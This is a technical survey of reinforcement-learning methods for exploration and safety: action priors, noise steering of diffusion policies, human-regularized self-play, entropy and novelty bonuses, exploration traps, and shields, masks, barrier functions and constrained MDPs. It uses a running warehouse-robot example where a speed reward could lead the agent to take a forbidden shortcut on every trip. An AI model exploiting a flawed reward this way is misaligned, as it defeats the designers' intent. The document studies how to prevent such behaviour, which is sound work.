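Biza and colleagues use the prior only to choose exploratory actions. This leaves the objective unchanged, whereas a penalty continues to influence the finished policy. Their robot arm stacks blocks under a depth camera, and each of the image's 8,100 pixels is a place where the arm could pick up or put down a block. Usually only a handful of these actions make progress. The prior is a neural network whose output f(s,a) estimates the probability that action a would be the best choice for at least one earlier task.

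The agent follows an ε-greedy rule but picks its random actions only from those where f(s,a) exceeds a threshold σ. Biza and colleagues set σ to about 0.1, which is low enough to include plausible actions that no earlier task required. The success rate fell when the agent occasionally tried a completely random action.

They tested the method on 16 simulated tasks, each to build a different structure with a roof. For each task, they learned a prior from the other 15, which they had solved by imitation learning, and then trained the agent without demonstrations. It learned 14 tasks within 100,000 episodes, compared with three when it explored randomly and four when a rule restricted it to places where there was an object. In the two tasks it failed to learn with the prior, exploration alone had completed the structure in only 1% to 4% of attempts. They also retrained the policies with simulated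 camera noise and tested eight of them on a real arm, with success in 68 of 80 trials.

This approach offers little control over the finished policy. The threshold applies only to exploratory actions, so the agent can still choose an excluded action if it estimates that the action has a high value. The experiments measured only whether the robot completed each structure. The method could speed up learning just as well if the reward were flawed.

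Bagatella and colleagues let the agent decide how much to rely on the prior. It samples its actions from a mixture,

(1 − λ(s)) π(a|s) + λ(s) π0(a|previous action)

Training increases λ(s) in states where the prior's actions have a higher estimated value than the policy's, and decreases it where their estimated value is lower. The prior can therefore guide the agent until the policy becomes better than the prior. As with Centa and Preux's weight, however, the reward determines when the agent stops following the prior.

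Even a prior this simple produces much better exploration than independent random actions. In an empty room, 20 runs of 500 steps covered 96% of the space with the state-free prior, compared with 33% for actions chosen uniformly at random and 88% for a hand-designed method that encourages steady movement. For a robot arm, coverage was 36% with the prior, 14% with random actions and 27% with the hand-designed method.

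The state-free prior learned only from reaching movements, but it also helped the arm with new tasks such as opening a window. A prior that also received the state learned the reaching task slightly faster but transferred poorly, which Bagatella and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar states in new tasks. State-free priors also have limits, since recordings of an arm reaching for points contain no grasping. Picking up an object and placing it elsewhere remained an open problem.

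### Steering a generative policy through its noise

Many recent robot policies are diffusion or flow models, which generate an action by starting with random noise, w, and refining it. Some add no more randomness while refining, so the state s and the noise w determine the action, a = f(s, w). When w is ordinary Gaussian noise, the actions resemble the demonstrations the model learned from.

Wagenmaker and colleagues leave this model unchanged and train a small second policy to choose the noise, w. At each step, this policy observes the state and picks w, the original model turns w into an action, and the robot carries it out. The reinforcement learning algorithm treats w as the action and the original model as part of the environment. The algorithm doesn't need access to the model's weights, so in principle developers could steer a proprietary model this way.

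Many noise values lead to nearly the same action, which the method can also exploit. One version first learns the value of real actions from experience. It then runs random noise through the model and looks up the value of each resulting action, so it can evaluate noise values the robot has never used. On one simulated task, this roughly halved the experience needed.

Steering also raised success rates on real robots. A policy trained on 10 demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and in 9 of 10 after about 40 practice episodes with steering. A strong existing method that used the same demonstrations as training data failed all 10, even when a person had corrected the robot's actions during training. With steering, the 3.3-billion-parameter generalist improved at turning on a toaster from 5 of 20 attempts to 18 of 20 after 80 episodes, and at putting a spoon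 on a plate from 15 of 20 to 19 of 20 after 65. With so few attempts, the spoon result could be partly luck, but chance is unlikely to explain the improvement on the toaster.

Steering also has the advantage of having no penalty weight to tune. In *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026) varied the weight from 0.01 to 300 in simulation. A penalty-based method worked well only near a particular value, which differed between tasks. Searching for that value on a real robot would be slow and risky. When they applied the same weight to the loss for training their steering method's base policy, the method remained stable across the range.

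Im and colleagues use a model that turns noise into an action in a single step, so they can directly calculate how to change the noise to increase the action's estimated value. Without a limit, the chosen noise kept growing until it no longer resembled what the model had seen in training. They solve this by keeping the noise on a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of dimensions, because high-dimensional Gaussian noise nearly always lies close to that sphere.

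Im and colleagues' method had the highest success rate on each of four real-robot tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task and no further practice. The earlier steering method, also limited to recorded data, failed all 20 attempts at plugging in a light bulb. Im and colleagues acknowledge that steering can't recover behaviour missing from the base policy.

Steering limits the agent to actions the base policy can produce, but it does not preserve how often they occur. If a generative policy at the warehouse junction takes the shortcut 1% of the time, some noise values must lead to it. A steering policy rewarded for speed could learn to choose one of those values on every trip. A KL penalty would discourage this, but steering alone does not penalize it. Steering is therefore a reasonable choice if everything the base policy might do is acceptable, but a poor one if the designers rely on some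 of its actions staying rare.

### Keeping whole action sequences close to the data

A prior over single actions can miss patterns that span several steps. For example, operators in a set of recordings might move around an obstacle by going left five times or right five times, equally often, while the camera image barely changes. A prior over single actions would give each direction a probability of one half at every step, so it would produce five moves in the same direction only once in 16 attempts on average. A prior over sequences of five actions could reproduce the operators' behaviour exactly.

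In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, Li, Zhou and Levine (2025) present Q-chunking, which trains a flow model on recorded behaviour to generate short sequences of actions, or chunks, usually five actions long. At each decision, the agent samples N chunks from the model, estimates the value of each as a whole, and carries out the best one in full. It then updates its value estimates using the rewards collected during the chunk and the estimated value of the best chunk it could choose next.

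Evaluating whole chunks also speeds up learning, because each update carries information about a reward back five steps. Standard multi-step methods do this too, but they can bias the estimate of a single action's value, because the rewards they use also depended on later actions chosen by an older policy. Q-chunking avoids this bias because it estimates the value of the exact action sequence that earned the rewards.

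Choosing the best of N samples keeps the agent close to the prior without an explicit penalty, since

KL(π||π0) ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 32, the limit is about 2.5 nats per chunk. Also, no choice can become more than N times as likely. If the warehouse robot drew 32 samples from the designers' original prior and chose the fastest option, it would take the shortcut with probability 1 − 0.99³², or about 27.5%. This probability would be the same if the shortcut's reward were 10 or 1,000 instead of 2, because only the ranking of the options matters. With a KL penalty, a large enough reward would make the shortcut almost certain.

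Li and colleagues tested Q-chunking on six domains of simulated robot manipulation with sparse rewards. Five domains came from the OGBench benchmark and had five tasks each, and the sixth had three. The agent trained for a million steps on recorded data and then for another million while acting in the simulator. On the 25 OGBench tasks, its final success rate averaged 86%, compared with 67% for the best earlier method. The gap was largest in the hardest domain, which involves four cubes, where Q-chunking reached 73% and the best competing method reached 36%.

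The gain seems to come from combining chunks with a prior. When the agent chose the best of N single actions from a similar prior, its success rate was 63%. An existing method that used chunks without a prior achieved 61%, slightly less than without chunks, though it also used a simpler type of policy. Longer chunks helped up to a point. In tests of a related version on tasks with three cubes, chunks of 10 actions worked best and chunks of 50 never succeeded. The robot doesn't react to new observations during a chunk, so a long chunk can commit it to a mistake.

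### Priors that keep behaviour compatible with people

Task success doesn't show whether people could predict an agent's behaviour or work with it. Researchers have studied this in games. Self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself, has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. Cooperation is harder because many conventions can work equally well, and self-play may settle on one that people don't use. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that agents left to invent their own way of communicating would almost certainly not speak English.

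*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used a policy cloned from human games as the prior. In chess, it combined this policy with a look-ahead search that balances a move's estimated value against its probability under the prior. The search approximately solves a KL-penalised problem with the divergence reversed, KL(π0||π). For players rated about 1900, the cloned policy predicted 53.2% of moves, and adding the search raised this to 54.3%. With some search settings, the program won over 90% of games against the cloned policy while still predicting human moves better than that policy did.

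The researchers then turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and move simultaneously. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages and must signal their intentions through their moves. Jacob and colleagues' algorithm, piKL, repeatedly simulates a turn and keeps a running average, Q(a), of how well each action performs against the other players' simulated choices. It then chooses a policy that balances Q(a) against divergence from human play. As the simulation continues, the policy approaches the usual optimum under a KL penalty, with Q(a) in place of the reward. The resulting player predicted human moves as accurately as the cloned policy did and played substantially better.

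Bakhtin and colleagues added self-play training and replaced the single penalty weight β with a range of values. The higher a player's β, the more closely it sticks to common human moves and the less freely it calculates. Their agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture of these styles but plays with a low β itself. It can therefore anticipate human conventions without copying every human weakness.

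Two versions of the agent played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, each game with one program and six anonymous people. They had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third on a standard measure of playing strength. An earlier agent trained by self-play without human data was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played poorly with others in the full game. Starting self-play from a human policy helped, but without a continuing penalty the agent still drifted from human conventions.

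*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) extended the approach to working with a human partner. Its method first models people of different skill levels, updating the policies that generate data but keeping the human prior fixed so that small departures from human conventions don't accumulate. It then trains an agent to cooperate with these models while staying close to a cloned human policy. During play, a further search corrects severe mistakes.

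*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) later applied the idea to driving. Simulated drivers that only imitate people often collide when they share a road. The paper instead trains the drivers together through self-play, with a small penalty for departing from a policy learned from human driving. They reached their goals 93% of the time, went off the road 3.5% of the time and collided 3% of the time, and their driving still resembled human records. The drivers are meant to stand in for human traffic when developers train and test autonomous vehicles in simulation, so they need to drive like people. A vehicle that learned among drivers with conventions that people don't share could be poorly prepared for real roads.

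## The case for general exploration

Every method in the previous section needs a source of good behaviour. General exploration instead rewards the agent for variety or novelty. Its supporters argue that this way nobody has to know the solution in advance, and the agent doesn't inherit anyone's mistakes.

With the designers' prior, the robot had almost no chance of finding the route that took the shortcut at all ten warehouse junctions. Choosing at random gave it better odds, which matters most when the best solution is one that no designer would think of. But those odds were still only one in 59,049, so researchers have looked for better ways to explore.

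### Soft actor-critic: keeping actions varied

Soft actor-critic is a widely used algorithm that adds an entropy bonus to the reward at every step:

E_π[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ,aₜ) + β H(π(·|sₜ)))]

The bonus acts like a KL penalty towards a uniform prior, so β is again the penalty weight, although papers on this algorithm call it the temperature. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe two networks that learn from stored experience. The critic estimates the soft Q function by moving each estimate towards

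r(s,a) + γ[Q(s′,a′) − β ln π(a′|s′)]

where a′ is an action that the current policy would choose in the next state. The actor is the policy itself, and each update moves it closer to a distribution proportional to exp(Q/β). With finitely many actions and a table of values, repeating exact versions of these steps provably leads to the best policy the actor can represent. Neural networks only approximate the steps, so they lose this guarantee.

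The right β depends on the size of the rewards, and a poor choice can badly hurt performance. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore let designers choose a target entropy, H̄, and have the algorithm adjust β by gradient descent on

J(β) = β (E[H(π(·|s))] − H̄)

The slope of J is the difference between the policy's entropy and the target. β falls when the entropy is above the target and rises when it is below. The target applies to the average entropy over visited states, so the agent can act less randomly in some states and more randomly in others.

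Designers often set the target entropy to minus the number of action dimensions, as Hussing and colleagues note. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions because it depends on the width of the range. For a single action between −1 and 1, a uniform policy has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A target of −1 corresponds to spreading actions evenly over about 18% of that range. Some versions lower the target during training. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for discrete actions, where the algorithm had performed poorly. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) also does this.

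A comparison on 19 Atari games suggests that an entropy bonus can help. In *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019) trained agents for 50 million steps with ordinary deep Q-learning and with soft Q-learning, which adds the bonus and is a relative of soft actor-critic for discrete actions. Soft Q-learning scored higher in 15 games and averaged 389%, compared with 356% for deep Q-learning, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%. These figures use each agent's best performance during training, a measure that Grau-Moya and colleagues consider not very robust.

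### Why random actions rarely reach distant states

An agent can vary its actions and still visit few different states. Suppose a robot has to pass 20 junctions in a row, each with one exit to the next junction and one back to the start. If it picks exits at random, its action entropy is at the maximum at every junction, but it needs about 2.1 million choices on average to get through.

Random movement explores slowly even without such setbacks, because steps in opposite directions cancel out. On a circular track of 100 cells, a robot that steps clockwise or counterclockwise at random visits about 16 different cells in 100 steps. A robot that always steps clockwise visits all 100, even though its action entropy is zero. Independent random actions did poorly for the same reason in Bagatella and colleagues' empty-room experiment.

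An entropy bonus doesn't solve this by itself. If every state has the same number of actions and the agent has not yet found any reward, the policy that earns the largest bonus is uniformly random. The agent therefore has to find its first reward by chance, after which the critic can guide it back.

### Spreading visits over states

A more direct approach rewards the agent for spreading its visits evenly. Adding up the occupancy measure over actions gives d_π(s), the share of visits that policy π makes to state s. The agent then maximises

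H(d_π) = −Σₛ d_π(s) ln d_π(s)

On the circular track, the clockwise robot comes close to the maximum of ln 100, or about 4.61 nats, if γ is close to 1.

No fixed reward function can express this goal, because the value of visiting a state depends on how often the agent already goes there. One solution is to work in rounds. The algorithm estimates d from recent experience, trains a policy on the reward −ln d(s), adds this policy to a mixture of earlier ones, and estimates d again. The reward is 4.6 for a state with 1% of the visits and 0.7 for a state with half of them. In large state spaces, where few states recur exactly, algorithms can estimate d from the distance between a state and its nearest neighbours in memory.

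Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, study a related objective that adds up the entropy of the agent's future actions and, optionally, the entropy of the next state given each action. This differs from the entropy of d_π, but it can also produce wide coverage. In one simulation, an agent with nine possible moves moved through four rooms, each with food in one corner. Every step used one unit of energy, food restored 10 units up to a maximum of 100, and an agent without energy could no longer move.

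An agent that maximised only future action entropy entered all four rooms over 50,000 steps. A random walker died before exploring much of the space, and a food-seeking agent spent most of its time near one source. The entropy-seeking policy was calculated from a complete model of the environment, so the experiment shows which behaviour the objective favours, but not how quickly an agent could learn that behaviour.

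The agent's drive to survive depends on how designers write the bonus. With an entropy bonus and nine available actions, a living agent can earn up to ln 9, or 2.20 nats, per step, while a dead one earns nothing. A KL penalty towards a uniform prior gives no such reward for staying alive, since it is zero both for a dead agent and for a living one that acts at random. The entropy bonus and the KL penalty are equivalent only when every state offers the same number of actions.

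### Rewarding novelty

Novelty bonuses depend on the agent's own history. The simplest version counts how often the agent has tried action a in state s, and changes the reward to

r(s,a) + c/√N(s,a)

With c = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first try, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, just as the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The learning algorithm treats the bonus as reward, so the bonus also raises the estimated value of actions that lead towards unfamiliar states, and the agent can head for those states deliberately.

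A robot that remembers where each exit led and always heads for the nearest untried one gets through the 20 junctions in at most 230 choices, instead of an average of 2.1 million. It needs no hint about which exits are correct.

Counting works poorly with camera images, because two images are almost never identical. Prediction error offers an alternative. The agent trains a model, f, to predict the next state, and earns a bonus of

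‖f(s,a) − s′‖²

The error is usually small for familiar events and large for new ones. However, a television showing random static would stay unpredictable, so the agent might never stop watching it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built a similar trap by making one of their four rooms move the agent at random. This room could attract or repel agents that valued the entropy of the next state, depending on the discount factor. Giving this entropy more weight made the room more attractive.

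Random network distillation avoids predicting the future. It uses a network, g, with random weights that never change, and trains another network, ĝ, to copy its output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error:

‖ĝ(s) − g(s)‖²

The output g(s) is always the same for a given state, so random transitions between familiar states cause no permanent error. But a screen that keeps producing images unlike any before could still keep the agent watching. None of these bonuses distinguishes useful novelty from useless or dangerous novelty.

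### Robustness to errors

An entropy bonus may also make the finished policy more robust. If two routes are equally good, the bonus keeps both in use, so the agent has a practised alternative if one is later blocked. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) cites a 2021 proof by Eysenbach and Levine that maximum-entropy training solves some robust control problems.

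The idea is easiest to see for a single decision among K actions. Suppose the real reward, r̃(a), may differ from the training reward, r(a), but only within the limit

(1/K) Σₐ exp([r(a) − r̃(a)]/β) ≤ 1

The lowest expected reward that a policy can then receive is

Σₐ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π||uniform)

Apart from a constant, this is the objective with an entropy bonus, so maximising that objective also maximises the worst case. With two actions and β = 1, a policy that always takes the same action could lose up to 0.69. A policy that picks each action half the time can't lose anything on average, because any drop in one action's reward comes with at least as large a rise in the other's.

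The protection covers only errors within this limit. It also isn't unique to general exploration, since the same result holds for a KL penalty when an action prior replaces the uniform distribution. The prior then determines which errors the policy can withstand.

### When the entropy bonus misleads

Some tasks require precision, and a bonus for randomness can steer the agent away from them. Zhang and colleagues show this with a choice between two branches. On the good branch, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. It earns 1 if the number lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. On the bad branch, it also picks a number but always earns −1. An agent that maximizes only reward takes the good branch and then acts precisely.

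With β = 1, the entropy bonus reverses this preference. The good branch requires the agent to keep its actions within a range of width 0.2, so it is worth about 1 + ln 0.2, or −0.61. The bad branch allows the whole range, which has width 2, and is worth −1 + ln 2, or −0.31. After discounting at γ = 0.99, the values are −0.603 and −0.304. The soft actor-critic agent learned to take the bad branch, while PPO, a common algorithm that Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned to take the good one. More training would not help the soft actor-critic agent, because the bad branch is optimal under its objective.

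Lowering β below about 0.87 would fix this example, but for any positive β, some reward for the bad branch produces the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding suitable states to any task with continuous actions can make the maximum-entropy policy arbitrarily bad at a chosen state without changing the policy that earns the most reward. This shows that serious failures are possible, but not how common they are.

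In experiments on simulated control tasks, soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and walking with a four-legged robot, but better at balancing a two-link arm, hopping and getting around a wall. PPO got stuck at the wall because moving straight towards the goal brought an immediate reward, while the entropy bonus kept soft actor-critic trying other directions. Results also depended on the details of the task. Soft actor-critic learned to fly the quadrotor with simplified physics but failed with a more realistic model.

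The algorithms differ in more than their use of entropy, so these comparisons alone don't prove that the bonus caused the failures. Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence by training a second critic without the entropy term and using its estimates wherever the two critics disagreed strongly. This mostly corrected the vehicle's and quadrotor's behaviour. Automatically tuning β helped on some of the difficult tasks but didn't beat PPO, since it uses the same β in every state. The researchers don't recommend their two-critic method for general use, because measuring the disagreement becomes impractical with many action dimensions.

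Researchers continue to build on maximum entropy. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (Thilges, Celik and colleagues, 2026) combines it with diffusion policies, which, unlike a standard bell-curve policy, can represent several separate clusters of good actions. The method matched or beat strong alternatives across 63 simulated environments, though this doesn't show how much the entropy bonus contributed.

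### Learning which actions matter

An entropy bonus also gives every action some probability, even useless or harmful ones. Suppose the agent has two actions, β is 1, and one action's Q value is 5 lower than the other's. The optimal policy still takes the worse action 0.7% of the time. That may be acceptable if the action wastes a second, but not if it injures someone.

Grau-Moya and colleagues address the problem of useless actions by replacing the uniform prior with one that the agent learns from its own behaviour. This prior, ρ(a), is a single distribution over actions for all states. For a fixed policy, the best choice of ρ is the policy's average over the states it visits:

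ρ(a) = Σₛ p(s) π(a|s)

where p(s) is the share of visits to state s. The average KL penalty then equals β times the mutual information between states and actions. The agent therefore pays for varying its behaviour between states, but not for repeating actions that are useful almost everywhere.

After each step, the algorithm moves the prior slightly towards the current policy:

ρ_new(a) = (1 − η) ρ_old(a) + η π(a|s)

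Here η is a small learning rate. The policy is proportional to ρ(a) exp(Q(s,a)/β), and the agent also draws its occasional exploratory actions from ρ. If the policy moves right 85% of the time in every state, and η is 0.002, the prior probability of moving right rises from 0.25 to about 0.77 in 1,000 steps. The algorithm lowers β as the value estimates improve, so the prior has less influence on the final policy.

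In a long corridor with the goal on the right, this agent learned faster than agents with a uniform prior or no prior. In a grid where it had to move left exactly once, it did about as well as the others. On the 19 Atari games, its median score was about 30% higher than soft Q-learning's and 50% higher than ordinary deep Q-learning's. It had the best score in 11 games and reached soft Q-learning's final performance in about half as many steps. Soft Q-learning improved only slightly when it drew its exploratory actions from the same kind of learned prior, which suggests that most of the benefit came from using the prior in the value estimates.

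*Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) extended the method to continuous actions. Across ten runs per task, the method consistently beat soft actor-critic on simulated robots with fewer dimensions. On more complex robots, it did much better with a four-legged "ant" but didn't always help. The method favours actions close to past ones, which may not be the best.

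The learned prior can also suppress an action that the agent needs. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe an action that is essential once but usually brings a large penalty. Its prior probability may fall so low that the agent never tries it where it would help. They suggest mixing the prior with a uniform distribution, which brings back some of the randomness they set out to reduce. The method also doesn't solve the problem of harmful actions, because the agent has to experience the harm before it can learn to avoid it. If the reward doesn't penalise the harm, the prior may even make it more likely.

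### Curiosity and traps

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that exploring enough to meet even a lenient standard of optimality can be fatal, leaving the agent no chance to learn from its mistake. The standard requires that, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero over time with probability 1. It is lenient because the best achievable value depends on where the agent has ended up, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal.

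Suppose a robot tries driving down a steep ramp a few times and then never again. Its experience is consistent with an environment in which one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. A computer program could describe that environment, so the guarantee has to hold there too, and a robot that had stopped trying would not meet it. The robot must therefore keep trying every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

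If one of those courses of action destroys the robot with probability at least ε each time it is tried, the robot's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, that is about 0.7% after 500 attempts. Eventually, the robot either is destroyed or no longer has recurring opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They prove a similar result for agents that only need to become optimal on average over time.

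The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximum reward forever. This seems a mild assumption, and all existing agents with such a guarantee explore in the same relentless way even without it. Requiring optimality in every computable environment is a much stronger condition, and most practical algorithms don't meet it. For example, an ε-greedy agent that explores less and less may never notice events that become rarer over time. Designers who know that no steep ramp leads to endless reward can also rule out environments where one does, which removes the argument for trying the ramp again.

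An agent can also have good reason to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can always get a reward of 0.5 per step from a safe action. Another action gives 0 at first but may start giving 1 forever at some unknown time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an even chance that the change never comes, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and still gets 0, the probability that the change will never come is 102/103. One more attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent should stop, even though it gives up the guarantee of eventual optimality.

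The theorem also requires that traps remain within reach, and it gives no estimate of how long disaster will take. In a simulator that resets after every crash, no trap is permanent. "Incapacitation" can also simply mean a well-placed limit on what the agent can do. The paper gives the example of a chess program, which nobody would call incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. The result is therefore not an argument against all general exploration, but it does show that an agent in a dangerous environment can't safely rely on trying everything, however intelligently it chooses what to try next.

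Cohen and colleagues' alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It asks the mentor to choose an action more often when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. When it chooses for itself, it maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it asking the mentor falls to zero.

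Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. Two of those three sought out information, much as a novelty bonus encourages, and all three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee did better because its mentor already knew the dangers, whereas general exploration works without such knowledge. Its guarantee also doesn't ensure complete safety, because Mentee could still enter a trap when acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

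## The case for hard limits on states and actions

Supporters of hard limits mainly argue that engineers can prove in advance that the agent will never do what a limit forbids, however much reward it would gain by doing so. Unlike Mentee's safety, a hard limit doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs being right.

### A cart and a cliff

Suppose a cart moves along a line towards a cliff at position 10. At each step, it can lower its speed by 1, keep it or raise it by 1, and then moves forward by its new speed. The designers forbid position 10 and beyond. At position 8 and speed 3, the cart is still on allowed ground, but even if it brakes, its speed only falls to 2, which takes it to position 10.

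A rule about positions alone therefore comes too late. A cart that starts at speed v and brakes at every step travels another

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

before it stops. At position x, it can stop in time only if

x + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 9

The states that meet this condition form the safe set. At position 8, speed 3 gives a total of 11, which is too high, while speed 2 gives exactly 9.

The cart chooses its actions, and the dynamics determine its resulting positions and speeds. A limit on states therefore has to be enforced by limiting actions, and designers need a model of the dynamics to work out which actions to forbid. If an action changes the cart's speed to u, the cart moves to x + u and needs a further distance of u(u − 1)/2 to stop. The action is safe if x + u(u + 1)/2 is at most 9. At position 3 and speed 3, this total is 6 for braking, 9 for keeping the same speed and 13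 for accelerating, so only accelerating is unsafe. If the cart keeps its speed, it reaches position 6 and must then brake at every step to stop at 9.

Designers can set a hard limit without a model that predicts an action's consequences if they object to the action itself. For example, sandboxes and tool permissions are hard limits that stop language-model agents from taking actions such as deleting files or contacting outside servers, regardless of the reward.

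### Masks and shields

A mask removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a safety function φ(s,a) that equals 1 if a verification method has shown the action to be safe and 0 otherwise. The masked policy is

π_m(a|s) = φ(s,a) π(a|s) / Σ_b φ(s,b) π(b|s)

Masking unsafe actions has the same effect as giving them a prior probability of zero. Suppose that without a mask, the cart at position 3 and speed 3 would brake with probability 0.2, keep its speed with probability 0.3 and accelerate with probability 0.5. If the mask rules out accelerating, the cart brakes with probability 0.4 and keeps its speed with probability 0.6.

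A shield checks each action after the agent chooses it and replaces it if it is unsafe. The same cart brakes with probability 0.7 if the replacement is always braking, and 0.45 if the shield picks a safe action at random. A shield works with any learning algorithm, whereas a mask needs one that can handle a changing set of actions. But the replacements can bias learning, because the agent's experience no longer comes from the actions it chose.

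When outcomes are random, designers may have to accept some risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

risk(s,a) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) p_min(s′)

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and p_min(s′) is the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there, assuming the safest possible behaviour. Their software allows actions whose risk is below a threshold. If there are none, it allows the least risky ones.

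They tested this as a mask in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. The agent had a 10% chance of slipping on each slippery tile. With mask thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, it earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a mask, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training. In another test, a mask that assumed the worst about an opponent's movements let the agent concentrate on reaching its goal, while the unmasked agent never learned to avoid the opponent.

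A threshold on each action's risk doesn't limit the total risk. An action with a 1% chance of disaster passes a 1% threshold every time, but an agent that takes it 100 times has a 63% chance of disaster. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always keep the total risk below a limit and also allow every policy that meets the limit.

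To see why, suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and a fatal one, and the designers accept a 50% risk of disaster. A robot that takes the fatal exit only in the left room meets this limit, as does one that takes it only in the right room. A shield that never interferes with either robot has to allow the fatal exit in both rooms, so it would also let a third robot take the fatal exit every time.

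A shield for the rule "never" avoids this problem. It can block every unsafe action and still allow every safe policy. But it blocks any action with even a tiny chance of eventual disaster, which may rule out most actions. Heck and colleagues also build shields that track earlier choices. These shields keep the total risk within the limit and block much less, but they may need to store many possible histories.

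### Safety filters and barrier functions

For continuous actions such as steering angles, designers often prefer to change the agent's choice as little as possible. A safety filter replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one:

minimise dist(a, ã) over ã, subject to φ(s,ã) = 1

One way to define the safe actions is with a barrier function, h(s), which is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. In continuous time, the filter requires

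dh/dt ≥ −κh

for some positive constant κ. The agent can approach the boundary of the safe set, where h is zero, but has to slow its approach as it gets closer. At the boundary itself, h can't fall any further.

For the cart, h can be the distance left over after an emergency stop, 9 − x − v(v − 1)/2. Because time moves in steps here, the corresponding rule requires the next value of h to be at least (1 − κ)h, with κ between 0 and 1. Braking leaves h unchanged, and keeping speed v reduces it by v. With κ = 1, the filter allows any action that keeps the cart in the safe set. With κ = 0.5, a cart at position 0 and speed 3 may keep its speed, because h falls from 6 to 3. At position 3 and the same speed, it has to brake, because keeping its speed would reduce h from 3 to 0.

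For many physical systems, a computer can find the closest action that meets a barrier condition quickly enough to control the system in real time. Finding a suitable h is the hard part, especially when obstacles move. Predictive filters instead search for a plan that starts with an action close to the agent's choice and ends somewhere the system can stay safe indefinitely. If the filter can't find a new plan at the next step, it continues with the old one.

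### Limits on the average

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, c(s,a), to the reward and a budget, d, for the expected total cost:

maximise E_π[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] subject to E_π[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ d

For example, the warehouse robot could pay a cost of 1 each time it crosses the work floor. The usual solution is the Lagrangian method, which maximises

E_π[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] − λ(E_π[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)] − d)

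and raises the multiplier λ while the cost is over budget. Unlike a fixed penalty weight, λ should rise if crossing the floor brings a larger reward, and the budget stays the same.

However, the budget limits only the average. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but the cost in one episode out of ten is four times the budget. With neural networks, the method doesn't guarantee that even the average stays within the budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also warns that the agent may break the limit while λ is still adjusting, so physical systems often need other safeguards.

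Designers can limit the probability that an agent enters an unsafe state during an episode by constraining its average total cost per episode. Suppose an episode has N steps and the probability must be at most δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/N to each unsafe step and −δ/N to each safe one. Without discounting, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Keeping its average at or below zero therefore keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't be higher than the expected number, so it is also at most δ.

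This condition is stricter than necessary. If δ is 0.05, it rules out a policy that becomes unsafe in only 1% of episodes but then stays unsafe for 10 steps, because the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.1.

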